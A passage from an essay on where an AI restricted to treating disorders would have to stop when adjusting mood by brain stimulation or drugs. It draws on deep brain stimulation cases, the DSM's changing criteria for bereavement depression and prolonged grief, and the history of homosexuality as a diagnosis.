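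Schermer notes that the woman's happiness might have been relief from a depression that accompanied her compulsions. If so, she also had a mood disorder, and the treatment-only rule would have let an AI keep the setting. Otherwise, the rule would have required an AI to switch it off, because a diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder permits treating the compulsions and the distress they cause, but not mood in general.

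Letting patients choose the level themselves instead is dangerous, even though they are the best judges of how they feel. Nautilus recounts a 1986 case of an American woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus and a control that let her adjust the current. She discovered that stimulation was erotic at nearly full power. Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on her finger. She is only one patient, and her implant was unusual, but her case is very close to what the rule is meant to prevent.

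### Four places to stop

The rule's writers could choose among at least four baselines. To compare them, suppose mood is measured on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and disorder begins below 30. Anna was cheerful for most of her life, with a score of 65, until depression lowered it to 28.

The most cautious baseline is just above the diagnostic cut-off. The AI would raise Anna to 30 and stop. It could hardly be accused of enhancing her, but she would still be less happy than about 98% of people. She might also fall ill again soon. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, note that anxiety and insomnia often linger after the main symptoms of depression have gone and strongly predict another episode. If treatment stopped at the same level at which it may begin, the AI would keep switching it on and off,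 so treatment should probably aim somewhat higher.

If the target were the population average, Anna would reach 50. This standard is easy to apply once people have fixed the norm, but it ignores what each patient was like when healthy. Anna would end up 15 points below her old self. A quieter woman who had always been at 38 until depression lowered her to 25 would end up 12 points above hers, with her illness used as an excuse to enhance her.

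Aiming for the person's own earlier level of mood avoids both results, and it matches how patients talk about recovery. BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* quotes a woman who said her stimulator had allowed her "to return to my best self". But she had been severely depressed since childhood, so she had no healthy adult level to return to.

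Even when a patient has an earlier mood to restore, somebody has to decide which part of the past counts. A person with bipolar disorder may remember a manic summer as the best time of her life. An AI that used a patient's good days as its standard could also raise that standard without limit. Suppose it set each month's target at the average of the better half of the previous month's days. If her daily mood scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the target would rise by about 8 points a month for as long as treatment kept bringing her average mood up to it.

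Circumstances change too. If Anna was at 65 when she had a husband and a job she loved, and has since lost both, then raising her back to 65 would not only cure her depression but also make her as happy as she was before those losses.

The last option is to remove the symptoms and leave the resulting mood alone. This is how the neurologist Helen Mayberg sees her work. She told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and that the rest is up to them. She compares depression to driving with one foot on the accelerator and the other on the brake, and stimulation to lifting the foot off the brake. One patient, who had once had a drinking problem, went home after the operation and waited for euphoria, and Mayberg had to tell her that none was coming.

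This baseline suits an AI because a list of symptoms is finite, which gives the AI a clear point at which to stop. Schlaepfer, however, thinks the central symptom of depression is anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. If he is right, removing the symptoms means restoring pleasure, and "0" is no longer an obvious place to stop.

Figee and colleagues report that stimulating two sites in the reward circuit mainly produces an immediate lift in mood and a greater capacity for enjoyment. Stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, Mayberg's usual site, also relieves negative mood and slowness of movement. The electrode's location could therefore partly determine whether treatment removes something bad or adds something good.

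Schlaepfer's view makes Mayberg's baseline harder to apply but doesn't refute it. Following Wakefield's account, an AI could stop raising the patient's mood once she responded to events again, whatever the level of her mood. It could check whether she enjoyed a visit from a friend, and whether her mood still fell when the friend cancelled. The German patient at 4 volts would presumably have failed the second check.

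### Overtaking the person next door

Ben has been at 31 all his life. He is gloomy but does not qualify for treatment because he is one point above the cut-off. The table shows where Anna would end up under each baseline, assuming that her depressive symptoms account for 15 of the points she lost and that the loss of her marriage and job accounts for the rest.

| Baseline | Anna's mood after treatment | Compared with Ben |
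|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 30 | 1 point lower |
| Symptoms removed | 43 | 12 points higher |
| Population average | 50 | 19 points higher |
| Her own earlier level | 65 | 34 points higher |

Before treatment, Anna was slightly worse off than Ben. Under the last baseline, she would become happier than 93% of the population, while his mood would stay the same.

A different cut-off would not solve this. If the AI moved it to 32, Ben would qualify, but someone at 32.5 would have the same complaint. As long as the AI leaves everyone above the cut-off alone, any patient it raises clearly past that point will overtake somebody who started out happier. It could avoid this by giving smaller boosts to people who start higher. For example, it could raise everyone below 50 halfway to 50, which would take Anna to 39 and Ben to 40.5. The order would stay the same, but the AI would be treating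 half the population.

So for patients to recover properly, the rule has to let some of them overtake people it leaves untreated. Ben loses nothing when Anna gets better and has no reason to resent her treatment. His complaint is that the AI refuses to help him too, although it could.

The philosopher Norman Daniels discusses a similar case from paediatrics. Two 11-year-old boys are equally short, and without treatment both will grow to about 160 centimetres. Johnny lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and his parents are of average height. Billy makes a normal amount of the hormone but has very short parents. Both would have the same trouble reaching shelves and getting picked for teams, yet only Johnny has a disease. If doctors treat only Johnny, he may become much taller than Billy.

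Daniels defends the line between the boys as a reasonable guide to what health insurance should cover, while accepting that it can look arbitrary. Johnny's treatment has a natural target, the height he would have reached without the tumour. Doctors can estimate this from his parents' height, and his bones will eventually stop growing even with treatment. An AI can similarly aim for Anna's earlier mood, but there is no such estimate for a patient who has been depressed since childhood. Mood also has no age at which it stops responding to treatment.

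The comparison also makes it harder to justify refusing Ben. Much of the benefit of being tall comes from being taller than other people, so if every short boy took growth hormone, they would gain less than they hoped. Happiness mostly doesn't depend on being happier than other people, so Ben would feel better at 45 than at 31 even if everyone else's mood rose too. His own interests give no reason to turn him away, so the reason has to be the danger of letting an AI decide whose ordinary temperament needs improving.

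### Elation that falls short of mania

Mania is a disorder, so the concept of disorder rules out an AI causing it, but evidence from Parkinson's disease suggests that this upper limit on mood is too high. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to improve movement in Parkinson's patients, and elation is an unwanted side effect.

*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (Seritan, Spiegel and colleagues, 2021) reports a review of 82 patients' records, which found that deep brain stimulation had caused elevated mood in nine (11%). One 73-year-old man began sleeping less and spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's, convinced that he was going to solve it. Such episodes rarely meet the DSM's criteria for mania or hypomania. An AI forbidden only to cause a diagnosable disorder could therefore leave many of these patients in an elevated mood.

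Seritan and colleagues want future editions of the DSM to include the condition among the bipolar disorders. That would close the gap, but a committee's revision of the DSM would also have changed the upper limit on what an AI may do to mood.

Another of their patients shows how badly a mood score can mislead. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024, *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*) filmed him while they changed his stimulation settings and had him fill in a questionnaire on which higher scores mean worse mood. He was calm at first and scored 51. When they raised the voltage on the right side of his brain, his score fell to 43, with little visible change. When they also switched on a lower electrode contact on the left side, his score fell to −4. He paced the room, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner by the leg and waved his arms as if conducting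 an orchestra. He scored 46 after they restored his original settings.

An AI told to make the score as low as possible would have kept him at −4. It would have had little warning from his other answers, because he rated his excitement at that point at only 5 out of 10. At home, after an earlier episode, he had said he was doing things he both wanted and did not want to do.

A cap on the voltage would be a crude safeguard. This man tolerated 3.5 volts on the right with little effect on his mood, but several patients Seritan and colleagues describe became elated at around 1 volt or 1 milliamp. In several cases, the contact that caused elation also gave the best control of movement. Someone would have to set the limit separately for each patient, while watching how the patient behaved.

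### Putting the target into software

In the cases so far, a person chose the setting and could see the result. Most stimulators still work this way and are called open-loop. An adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its own current, so someone has to write the target into its software in advance.

Regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States have approved adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease. These devices usually track beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second, in one of the brain regions that control movement. *Disruption of parkinsonian brain oscillations* (2025) reports that clinical trials have used only a few simple kinds of feedback. In the simplest, known as bang-bang control, the device switches between two levels of stimulation when the signal crosses a threshold.

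The same implant could run a program that stops once the signal falls below a threshold, or one that keeps adjusting the current until the signal can fall no further. For the German patient, this would have been the difference between 3 volts and 4.

Depression is harder because no brain rhythm tracks it as reliably as beta activity tracks stiffness and slowness in Parkinson's disease. The January 2025 review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five studies of closed-loop stimulation for psychiatric conditions, each with one to five participants, and only one of the studies was about depression.

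The woman who returned to her "best self" had a stimulator of this kind. Her doctors spent ten days recording from several parts of her brain to find a pattern that went with her symptoms. The implant then monitored her amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, for that pattern. According to *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, the device is meant to deliver short bursts only when the depressive pattern appears. In *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) imagine a similar use for an epilepsy patient who later becomes depressed. Doctors would reprogram the patient's existing implant to also deliver stimulation when depressive symptoms rose. In effect, the software would apply Mayberg's baseline, since the device acts against a symptom and otherwise leaves mood alone.

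How well that works depends on what the pattern measures. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025) reports that in a trial with 26 patients, half responded to ordinary open-loop stimulation and 35% reached remission. Patients with less theta, a slow brain rhythm, in the stimulated region tended to do better. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports that theta followed passing anxiety as well as depression, and that researchers were exploring it as a signal for closed-loop devices. A stimulator that suppressed theta whenever it rose might therefore also calm a patient who was anxious for a good reason, such as finding a lump in her breast.

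Mayberg's group has found a slower signal. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2025) describes a pattern at the site she usually stimulates that shows whether a patient's recovery is stable. The pattern came from a study in which 90% of patients responded within 24 weeks and 70% reached remission, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026). A device that reacted only when this signal drifted back towards illness over days or weeks would leave ordinary good and bad moods alone, so the signal suits a treatment-only rule better than one that changes from minute to minute.

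The most ambitious system so far is DeepAxtiv, which a team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled in November 2026. One part chooses where to stimulate each patient, another turns brain activity into measures of depressive symptoms, and a third adjusts the current. 吴, 岳 and 周 (2026) explain in *难治性抑郁症患者迎来新希望！浙大团队脑机接口精准“对症治疗* that the third part predicts how the brain will respond and works backwards to the best settings. This is closer to optimisation than to a simple threshold, so the definition of "best" matters a great deal.

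The team reports that all six of its first patients responded and five reached remission, within one to eight weeks. According to Faisal's *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial* (2026), the team counted a patient as responding if their score on the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depression, fell by more than half, and as in remission if the score was seven or below. The trial had no control group. Inside BCI, in *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), considers the strongest evidence to be a test on one woman, whose symptoms changed markedly when doctors turned the device off and eased when they turned it back on.

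A remission score is a sensible way to judge a trial but an incomplete target for software. The Hamilton scale counts symptoms of depression, so a contented person and a blissful one could both score close to zero. A program that aimed for seven or below would have no reason to push a patient into bliss, but it also couldn't detect if it had. The head of one of the hospitals involved told 吴 and colleagues that the aim was to help patients return to normal life. That is a different standard, and a relative could probably judge it better than software could from electrode readings.

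### What the engineers expect

People who build adaptive stimulators expect that someone will try to use them on healthy people. Kostick-Quenet, Kalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, interviewed 23 researchers at six American institutions. Sixteen (70%) said adaptive stimulation could be used for enhancement, five said it could not, and two were unsure. Some thought attempts had already begun, particularly for military purposes. All 23 said nobody should consider such uses until researchers better understood where to stimulate and what stimulation does.

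The 70% is not a forecast, because the sample is small and the question was about what is possible. The comments are more informative than the figure. One researcher described turning on an electrode, seeing the patient become euphoric, and thinking that the field needed an "ethical override principle". Another admitted to having some understanding of diseased brain circuits but not a good understanding of normal ones. This limited understanding is a serious obstacle to using normal functioning as a target, and another reason to aim at removing symptoms.

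The interviewers defined enhancement as raising someone's abilities above both the average person's level and the level health requires. Ben was already healthy at 31, but raising him to 50 would not be enhancement by that definition, because he would only reach the average. An AI that used this definition as its limit could raise the mood of everyone in the less happy half of the population.

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026), a review by a researcher in military medical psychology, lists improving the cognition of healthy people as an emerging application of the technology, alongside treating epilepsy and depression.

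Lampert and colleagues want adaptive devices to have safe zones of stimulation and a fallback mode for when something goes wrong. An AI that controlled an implant should have both. These safeguards would limit the current and catch malfunctions, but a device that works perfectly can still respond to the wrong thing. If a patient's mother died, the signal that had tracked the patient's depression might well rise again, and the software would need an instruction about whether to treat grief.

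## Grief and sadness in successive editions of the DSM

A treatment-only rule for AI, if based on the DSM, would have been different in 1980, 1994, 2013 and 2022. Human grief presumably stayed much the same, but the American Psychiatric Association changed its criteria. Those changes would have altered how soon after her spouse's death an AI could start treating a widow.

### Why five symptoms

A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms. Patients can meet the criteria with 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two patients who meet them may share only one symptom. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* notes that under DSM-IV, a patient's circumstances made no difference to the diagnosis unless someone close to them had died.

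Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-III, later told the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat that his group had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient should have to be diagnosed with depression. The group settled on five because four seemed too few and six too many.

In 1998, Kendler and Gardner used data on twins in Virginia to test whether the five-symptom threshold marks a real boundary, which would mean that people just above it do worse than people just below it. According to *A Descriptive Analysis of Minor Depression*, they found that five or more symptoms predicted depression a year later no better than three or four did. People below the threshold can also be in serious trouble, since recurrent thoughts of death are among their most common symptoms.

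A doctor can use the threshold of five symptoms as a guideline, but a treatment-only rule has to either permit or forbid an AI to act. An AI with a motive to treat would need to find only one more symptom in a person who had four, and tiredness or poor concentration is easy to find in anyone whose husband has just died.

### The exception for bereavement

From 1980, doctors who followed the DSM did not diagnose major depression in a recently bereaved person unless the symptoms were unusually severe or prolonged. Lamb, Pies and Zisook trace this exception largely to the psychiatrist Paula Clayton and her colleagues, who studied more than 200 widows and widowers. A month after their spouses died, 35% met the criteria for depression, which was common enough to look more like a part of mourning than an illness.

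DSM-III set no fixed time limit on the exception for bereavement, but DSM-IV limited it to two months. In *Bereavement and the Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode*, Gilman, Breslau and colleagues (2012) list the features that allowed an earlier diagnosis of depression: marked impairment, suicidal thoughts, a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness, slowed movement or psychotic symptoms. Discover's *Depressed or Bereaved? (Part 2)* reports that Wakefield thought DSM-IV had made the exception too narrow because it had lowered the threshold for calling grief severe or prolonged.

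Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Removal of the Bereavement Exclusion in the DSM-5* that the exception never covered any misfortune other than bereavement. A woman with the same symptoms could receive the diagnosis after two weeks if her husband had left her, but not if he had died.

DSM-5 dropped the exception for bereavement in 2013, so a doctor could diagnose major depression in a mourner two weeks after a death. The same edition listed "persistent complex bereavement disorder", but only in an appendix of conditions for further study. *Prolonged grief* attributes this placement to a reluctance to treat grief as pathological. That makes the two decisions an odd pair, because someone who had longed for a dead child for ten years but was not depressed still had no specific diagnosis. The article also warns that mourners might now get antidepressants too early, although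 these drugs had done little for prolonged grief.

### A diagnosis for grief itself

Grief and depression are different conditions, though they can occur together. A depressed person may take no interest in anything, whereas a grieving person may intensely want one thing they cannot have. Prolonged grief disorder, added in DSM-5-TR in 2022, requires persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with thoughts of them. It also requires at least three of eight further symptoms. *In Defense of Disordered Grief* lists all eight, including numbness, disbelief, loneliness, avoiding reminders of the loss and feeling that life is meaningless. The death must have occurred at least 12 months earlier for adults, and the grief must clearly exceed what the person's culture expects.

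One account of the 12-month requirement for prolonged grief disorder comes from The New York Times (2022), which reports that the two leading research groups both thought they could identify the disorder after six months. Holly Prigerson, who led one of the groups, said the American Psychiatric Association "begged and pleaded" for a full year to avoid a public backlash, and that this was politically smart.

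*A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* compares her story with Zachar, First and Kendler's published history of the committee's work, which doesn't mention any begging. In their account, the expert panel kept the 12-month limit from the DSM-5 appendix, partly because evidence suggested that clinicians disliked the six-month limit in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Both accounts may be true, but neither gives a reason to think that anything happens to a grieving person at 12 months.

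The one-year limit is only a minimum for diagnosis and does not define how long normal grief lasts. A person who still grieves after a year has the disorder only if the grief is also severe, impairing and culturally unusual.

A bigger difficulty is that the general definition of mental disorder requires a dysfunction, and *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* finds no clear statement of what the dysfunction is in prolonged grief. The researchers mostly pointed to distress, impairment and a raised risk of other problems. In the article's view, there is a dysfunction in the everyday sense that grieving isn't going as it is supposed to, but "supposed to" refers to personal and social norms. An AI that relied on those norms would have to treat a widow in one town and leave her alone in another where people expected widows to mourn for life.

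### One widow, four editions

Suppose a 60-year-old woman's husband dies. She is low for most of the day, enjoys nothing, sleeps badly, eats little and can't concentrate. She longs for her husband, can't believe he is gone, avoids his study and feels that her life has no meaning. She still does her job, though with difficulty. She isn't suicidal, doesn't think she is worthless, and moves and speaks at her normal speed. All of this is equally true three weeks, four months and thirteen months after the death. By thirteen months, her grief has gone well beyond what people around her expect.

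| Edition | Three weeks | Four months | Thirteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | No | Depends on the doctor | Depends on the doctor, probably yes |
| DSM-IV (1994) | No | Yes, for depression | Yes, for depression |
| DSM-5 (2013) | Yes, for depression | Yes, for depression | Yes, for depression |
| DSM-5-TR (2022) | Yes, for depression | Yes, for depression | Yes, for depression and prolonged grief |

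An AI that followed DSM-IV would have had to wait two months before intervening, but under DSM-5 it could have started at once. The answer also depends on where the AI is used. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports that ICD-11 still excludes episodes better explained by bereavement, so an AI using it would probably not intervene with the widow at three weeks.

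The AI could already treat her, but the last row matters if a diagnosis permits an AI to treat only the symptoms of that disorder. A diagnosis of depression would then let it restore her appetite and her capacity for pleasure, and a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder would let it act on her longing for her husband. It could act on that longing the day after the first anniversary of his death but not the day before. If she had the longing without the depression, the AI could treat her only under DSM-5-TR, and only after that anniversary.

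The 12-month limit looks like a committee's choice of words, which shouldn't change what an AI may do. Removing the bereavement exception is a harder case, because supporters of the removal said they were correcting a factual mistake.

### Whether bereavement is a special case

The sociologist Allan Horwitz and Wakefield argued in *The Loss of Sadness* (2007) that the criteria count ordinary sadness as illness because they ignore its cause. They thought the bereavement exception was right but far too narrow, because people also lose marriages, jobs and homes, and a properly working mood system should respond to those losses too.

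With Schmitz and First, they used the National Comorbidity Survey, a large study of mental disorders in the American population, to compare depression after bereavement with depression after other losses. Within each group, they separated "uncomplicated" episodes, which were short and lacked the severe features on the DSM's list, from the rest. Uncomplicated episodes looked much the same whichever loss had caused them, and were milder than the complicated ones. The researchers concluded that the exception should cover other losses.

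Kendler and his colleagues also compared depression after bereavement with depression after other stressful events, in *Differences Between Bereavement-Related Depression and Depression Related to Other Stressful Life Events* (2008). The two were similar in duration, severity and risk of recurrence, and in the risk of depression in the person's twin. People who had lost nobody met the DSM-IV criteria for normal grief as often as the bereaved did. But according to NEJM Clinician's summary, the bereaved felt less guilt, lost more interest in things and were less likely to seek treatment.

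Both sides found that bereavement is much like other losses, but they drew opposite conclusions. Kendler defended the draft of DSM-5 by arguing that if doctors diagnose depression after a divorce, they should also diagnose it after a death. Wakefield would achieve the same consistency by no longer diagnosing many of the people who are miserable after a divorce. This similarity doesn't settle the dispute, because it gives no independent reason to think that either kind of misery is an illness. *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5* attributes the dispute partly to different values about where normal ends and partly to disagreement over which studies mattered.

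A more useful comparison is between the excluded mourners and everyone else with depression. Gilman and colleagues made it using a survey of 43,093 American adults, 20% of whom had at some time had enough symptoms for a depressive episode. Of these cases, 91.5% were unrelated to bereavement, and 6.2% followed a death but qualified for a diagnosis because they were long or severe. The exception covered only the remaining 2.3%.

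The excluded mourners were healthier than other depressed people by most measures. They had about a third as many lifetime depressive episodes, and their odds of being depressed in the following three years were also about a third as high. They did not differ significantly in later disorders from people who had never been depressed, but with only 196 excluded mourners, the study could easily have missed a difference.

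This supports Horwitz and Wakefield, but another result makes it harder to argue for restoring the old wording. Mourners with "complicated" depression, whom DSM-IV classed as ill, also had fewer episodes and lower later risks than other depressed people. They were closer to the excluded mourners than to other depressed people. If there is a line between normal and pathological grief, DSM-IV therefore seems to have drawn it in the wrong place.

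*Drs. Kendler and Zisook Reply* objects that it is uninformative to show that complicated cases are more severe than uncomplicated ones. This is a fair objection, because severity is part of what makes a case complicated. It applies less to Gilman and colleagues, who looked at what happened to people later. Still, people probably do better after a short, mild depression than after a long, severe one, whatever the cause, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the original episode was healthy.

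### The cost of waiting

Defenders of the change were also worried about people who needed help. Pies complains about headlines that psychiatrists wanted to make normal grief a mental disorder. He replies that the DSM-5 change affects only mourners who meet the full criteria for depression, and that losing someone does not make a person immune to depression.

By Clayton's figures, about 70 of 200 newly widowed people would be depressed after a month, and about 23 of those would stay depressed for at least a year. An AI that treated all 70 at once would treat about 47 people who were going to recover within the year anyway. If it waited to see who recovered, it would leave the other 23 untreated in the meantime.

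DSM-IV's bereavement exception kept fewer mourners from help than it might have, because it allowed an early diagnosis of depression for those who were suicidal or severely impaired. By Gilman and colleagues' figures, it excluded about half a percent of adults over a lifetime, or 500,000 people in a country of 100 million adults. Extending the exception to every kind of loss, as Horwitz and Wakefield want, would affect many more people.

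Three weeks after a death, waiting seems the better policy for an AI with access to powerful treatments. Most mourners recover, and there is only weak evidence that those covered by the bereavement exclusion go on to further illness. Under DSM-5, a doctor can diagnose depression and then see the patient again in a month. A rule for an AI would need to state that delay explicitly, with an exception for danger.

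### How many people have prolonged grief

Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, estimates from representative samples that 3–4% of bereaved adults probably have the disorder. *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* describes one such study, which found 4.2% under ICD-11 and 3.3% under DSM-5-TR. Other estimates are much higher. *Associated Comorbidities and Clinical Features of Prolonged Grief Disorder Diagnosis* cites pooled figures of 10–15%. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that about a quarter of people bereaved during the pandemic developed it.

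The low figures are more believable than the high ones. Eisma thinks the high figures come mostly from how researchers recruit participants. People who are suffering badly are more likely to volunteer for a study of grief. A review of 24 studies found an average of 16% where researchers took whoever was available and 5% where they sampled at random. Of the 13 studies that Li and colleagues combined, at least ten took whoever was available, six used questionnaires written for older definitions, and one Chinese sample seems to appear twice.

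More than 120 million people died of all causes during the pandemic. If each left five close mourners, 21 million people would be eligible for treatment at a rate of 3.5%, and 150 million at a rate of 25%.

An AI that screened every mourner would avoid the problem of volunteers, but most of the people it identified as having the disorder could be grieving normally. Suppose 4% of 100,000 mourners have the disorder, and a questionnaire correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It would correctly identify 3,600 people and wrongly identify 9,600. The AI would report a rate of 13%, and almost three-quarters of its patients would not have the disorder.

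Those patients might also resent the diagnosis. *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* describes a survey of 1,137 bereaved people by Thieleman, Cacciatore and Frances, in which 34.3% met the criteria on a questionnaire. When asked, 98.1% said their emotional responses were understandable and normal. More than half said it would be very unhelpful to hear from a professional that their grief was a mental disorder, and about 12% thought it would help. These people were probably more distressed than most mourners, but an AI would also be most likely to approach people like them.

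### Drugs for grief

The best evidence on drugs comes from a trial with 395 people, most of whom had lost someone more than two years earlier. Shear, Reynolds and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief*, gave them either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, and gave half of each group 16 sessions of a therapy designed for grief. Everyone also had regular, supportive visits with the person prescribing the pills. After 20 weeks, independent assessors judged how many were much or very much improved:

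| | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive visits only | 54.8% | 69.3% |
| Grief therapy as well | 82.5% | 83.7% |

The therapy clearly helped. The drug's apparent advantage without therapy could have been due to chance, although a trial of this size might also have missed a modest benefit. Adding citalopram to the therapy did not further reduce grief but did ease symptoms of depression. This is some evidence that the two conditions are separate, and suggests that an AI permitted to treat the widow's depression would not necessarily relieve her grief.

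In the therapy, patients revisited the death in imagination, looked at photographs, made plans and held an imagined conversation with the dead person. These exercises work through memory and thought, which are ordinary causes of mood, so the rule would let an AI offer a widow such conversations at any time, without a diagnosis.

Other researchers have tried to act on the longing more directly. Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021), in *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, suggest that prolonged grief resembles addiction because both involve the brain's reward pathway. They planned to test naltrexone, which doctors prescribe for alcohol or opioid dependence. The trial was meant to have 48 participants but enrolled only nine, too few to show whether the drug worked. A second trial, Texas Tech University's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder*, ended early with seven participants.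 UVA Health's *Can Psilocybin Help People With Prolonged Grief?* (2025) announces a 20-person trial at the University of Virginia of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms.

Naltrexone would test what the rule allows an AI to do to desire. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* warns that the drug would probably also make people feel less close to the living, just when they need company. Even a drug without that side effect would work by making a widow want her husband less. The comparison with addiction is also weaker than it looks, because Wakefield counts addiction as a disorder partly on the grounds that the brain did not evolve to handle the drugs involved, and it presumably did evolve to handle attachment to other people.

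### The widow under each account of disorder

Boorse would compare the widow's response with how people typically respond to such a loss. After a month, 35% of widowed people are depressed. On his account, at most a quarter of a population can be diseased, so meeting the criteria for depression can't be enough to count as diseased at three weeks. By a year, about 12% are still depressed. If only the lowest 2.3% count as diseased, the widow might well be healthy even at thirteen months, but a cut-off that included more people would count her as diseased.

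For Wakefield, the time since the widow's husband died matters only as evidence of whether a mechanism has failed. At three weeks, there is no reason to think one has. Thirteen months of unchanged grief would be a reason, since he expects normal grief to ease as people adapt, and it would be a stronger one if even her grandchildren's visits gave her no pleasure. At four months, he would probably want to know more about her life. If her husband's death had also left her poor and friendless, her misery might still be a normal response to her circumstances. He would ask the same questions about a divorced woman, which no edition of the DSM has required.

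Value-laden accounts make the three dates harder to distinguish, because she feels just as bad at each. If a disorder is a sufficiently bad state, she has one at three weeks. Kukla can avoid this conclusion by deferring to medicine's own standards, but those standards changed in 2013.

Someone who thinks that disorder depends on whether a condition is bad for the person could instead say that a widow's early grief isn't bad for her overall, because it is a fitting response to the death of a husband she loved. Many mourners would agree, and might be troubled if they felt nothing. But if her grief is fitting because her husband is dead, it is hard to see why it should stop being fitting after a year. This view doesn't set a date after which grief becomes a disorder, so an AI that followed it would probably have to ask her whether she wanted to grieve less.

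## Sexual desire as a diagnosis

Psychiatrists have long tried to change what people want sexually. For two decades the DSM classed same-sex attraction as a disorder, and it still contains diagnoses for wanting sex too little. An AI that followed the manual at the time would have been barred from changing most people's desires, but allowed to change those of a minority who had nothing wrong with them.

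### Homosexuality in the DSM from 1952 to 2013

According to Drescher's *Out of DSM* (2015), the first DSM listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and DSM-II moved it to the "sexual deviations" in 1968. Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, recalled that almost everyone in the field, himself included, took it for granted that homosexuality was "a very severe illness" (Columbia Magazine).

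Psychiatrists had based this view mostly on patients. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. American psychiatry largely ignored her work until gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

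In December 1973 the association's trustees removed the diagnosis. Time's *An Instant Cure* reports that 13 voted for the change, two abstained and four were absent. Opponents then forced a referendum, in which 58% of about 10,000 voters upheld the decision. If about 800 of those who upheld it had voted the other way, an AI tied to the manual could have gone on treating gay people as ill. No new evidence about gay people had emerged in 1973, since Hooker's results were already more than a decade old.

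The trustees also created a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people attracted mainly to their own sex who were troubled by this or wanted to change. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-III replaced it with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality at odds with how a person wants to be. To receive this diagnosis, a patient had to want more heterosexual arousal and say explicitly that their homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressing.

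DSM-III-R dropped the diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality in 1987. Until DSM-5 came out in 2013, however, a catch-all category for other sexual disorders still gave lasting, marked distress about one's sexual orientation as an example. The American Psychiatric Association Foundation's *History of DSM and Homosexuality* says that every mention of homosexuality disappeared in 1987, which is true only of the word itself.

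### Spitzer's argument

In a paper included in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Spitzer argued that homosexuality in itself should no longer be classified as a disorder. He said that a manual of disorders should not list every way of functioning that falls short of the best, but only conditions that regularly cause distress or regularly go with a general impairment in social functioning. He argued that homosexuality in itself did not meet this standard, because many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well.

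Some of Spitzer's colleagues thought that failing to function heterosexually was enough of an impairment to make homosexuality a disorder. Spitzer replied that if falling short of an ideal made someone ill, the diagnostic manual would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism and vegetarianism. The same argument counts against the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete well-being. Spitzer added that he was not calling homosexuality normal or as valuable as heterosexuality.

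His argument for the new diagnosis is much weaker. He held that gay people who were unhappy with their orientation had a psychiatric condition because they were distressed. The same reasoning could turn any trait into a condition. If "height disturbance" means being short and distressed about it, then it always causes distress by definition. Critics of ego-dystonic homosexuality asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race were mentally ill as well, and Drescher says the diagnosis was dropped because of such objections.

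Spitzer wrote that psychiatrists would go on helping these patients to accept their orientation or, if they wished, to change it. Drescher thinks the new diagnosis gave legitimacy to conversion therapy, which tries to make gay people heterosexual. The published wording covered only people attracted to their own sex, although Drescher says the diagnosis also allowed for the unlikely case of an unhappy heterosexual who wanted to become gay. If the illness had been distress about one's orientation, the diagnosis should have covered distressed heterosexuals too.

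### Whether homosexuality had to be harmless

Wakefield's account counts a condition as a disorder only if it is harmful, so psychiatrists could establish that homosexuality is not a disorder by showing that it does no harm, whatever biologists later discover about its causes. Wakefield thinks Spitzer did this. Spitzer never decided whether homosexuality involved a dysfunction. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), he argued that the dispute was about the value of heterosexuality, not the facts about homosexuality.

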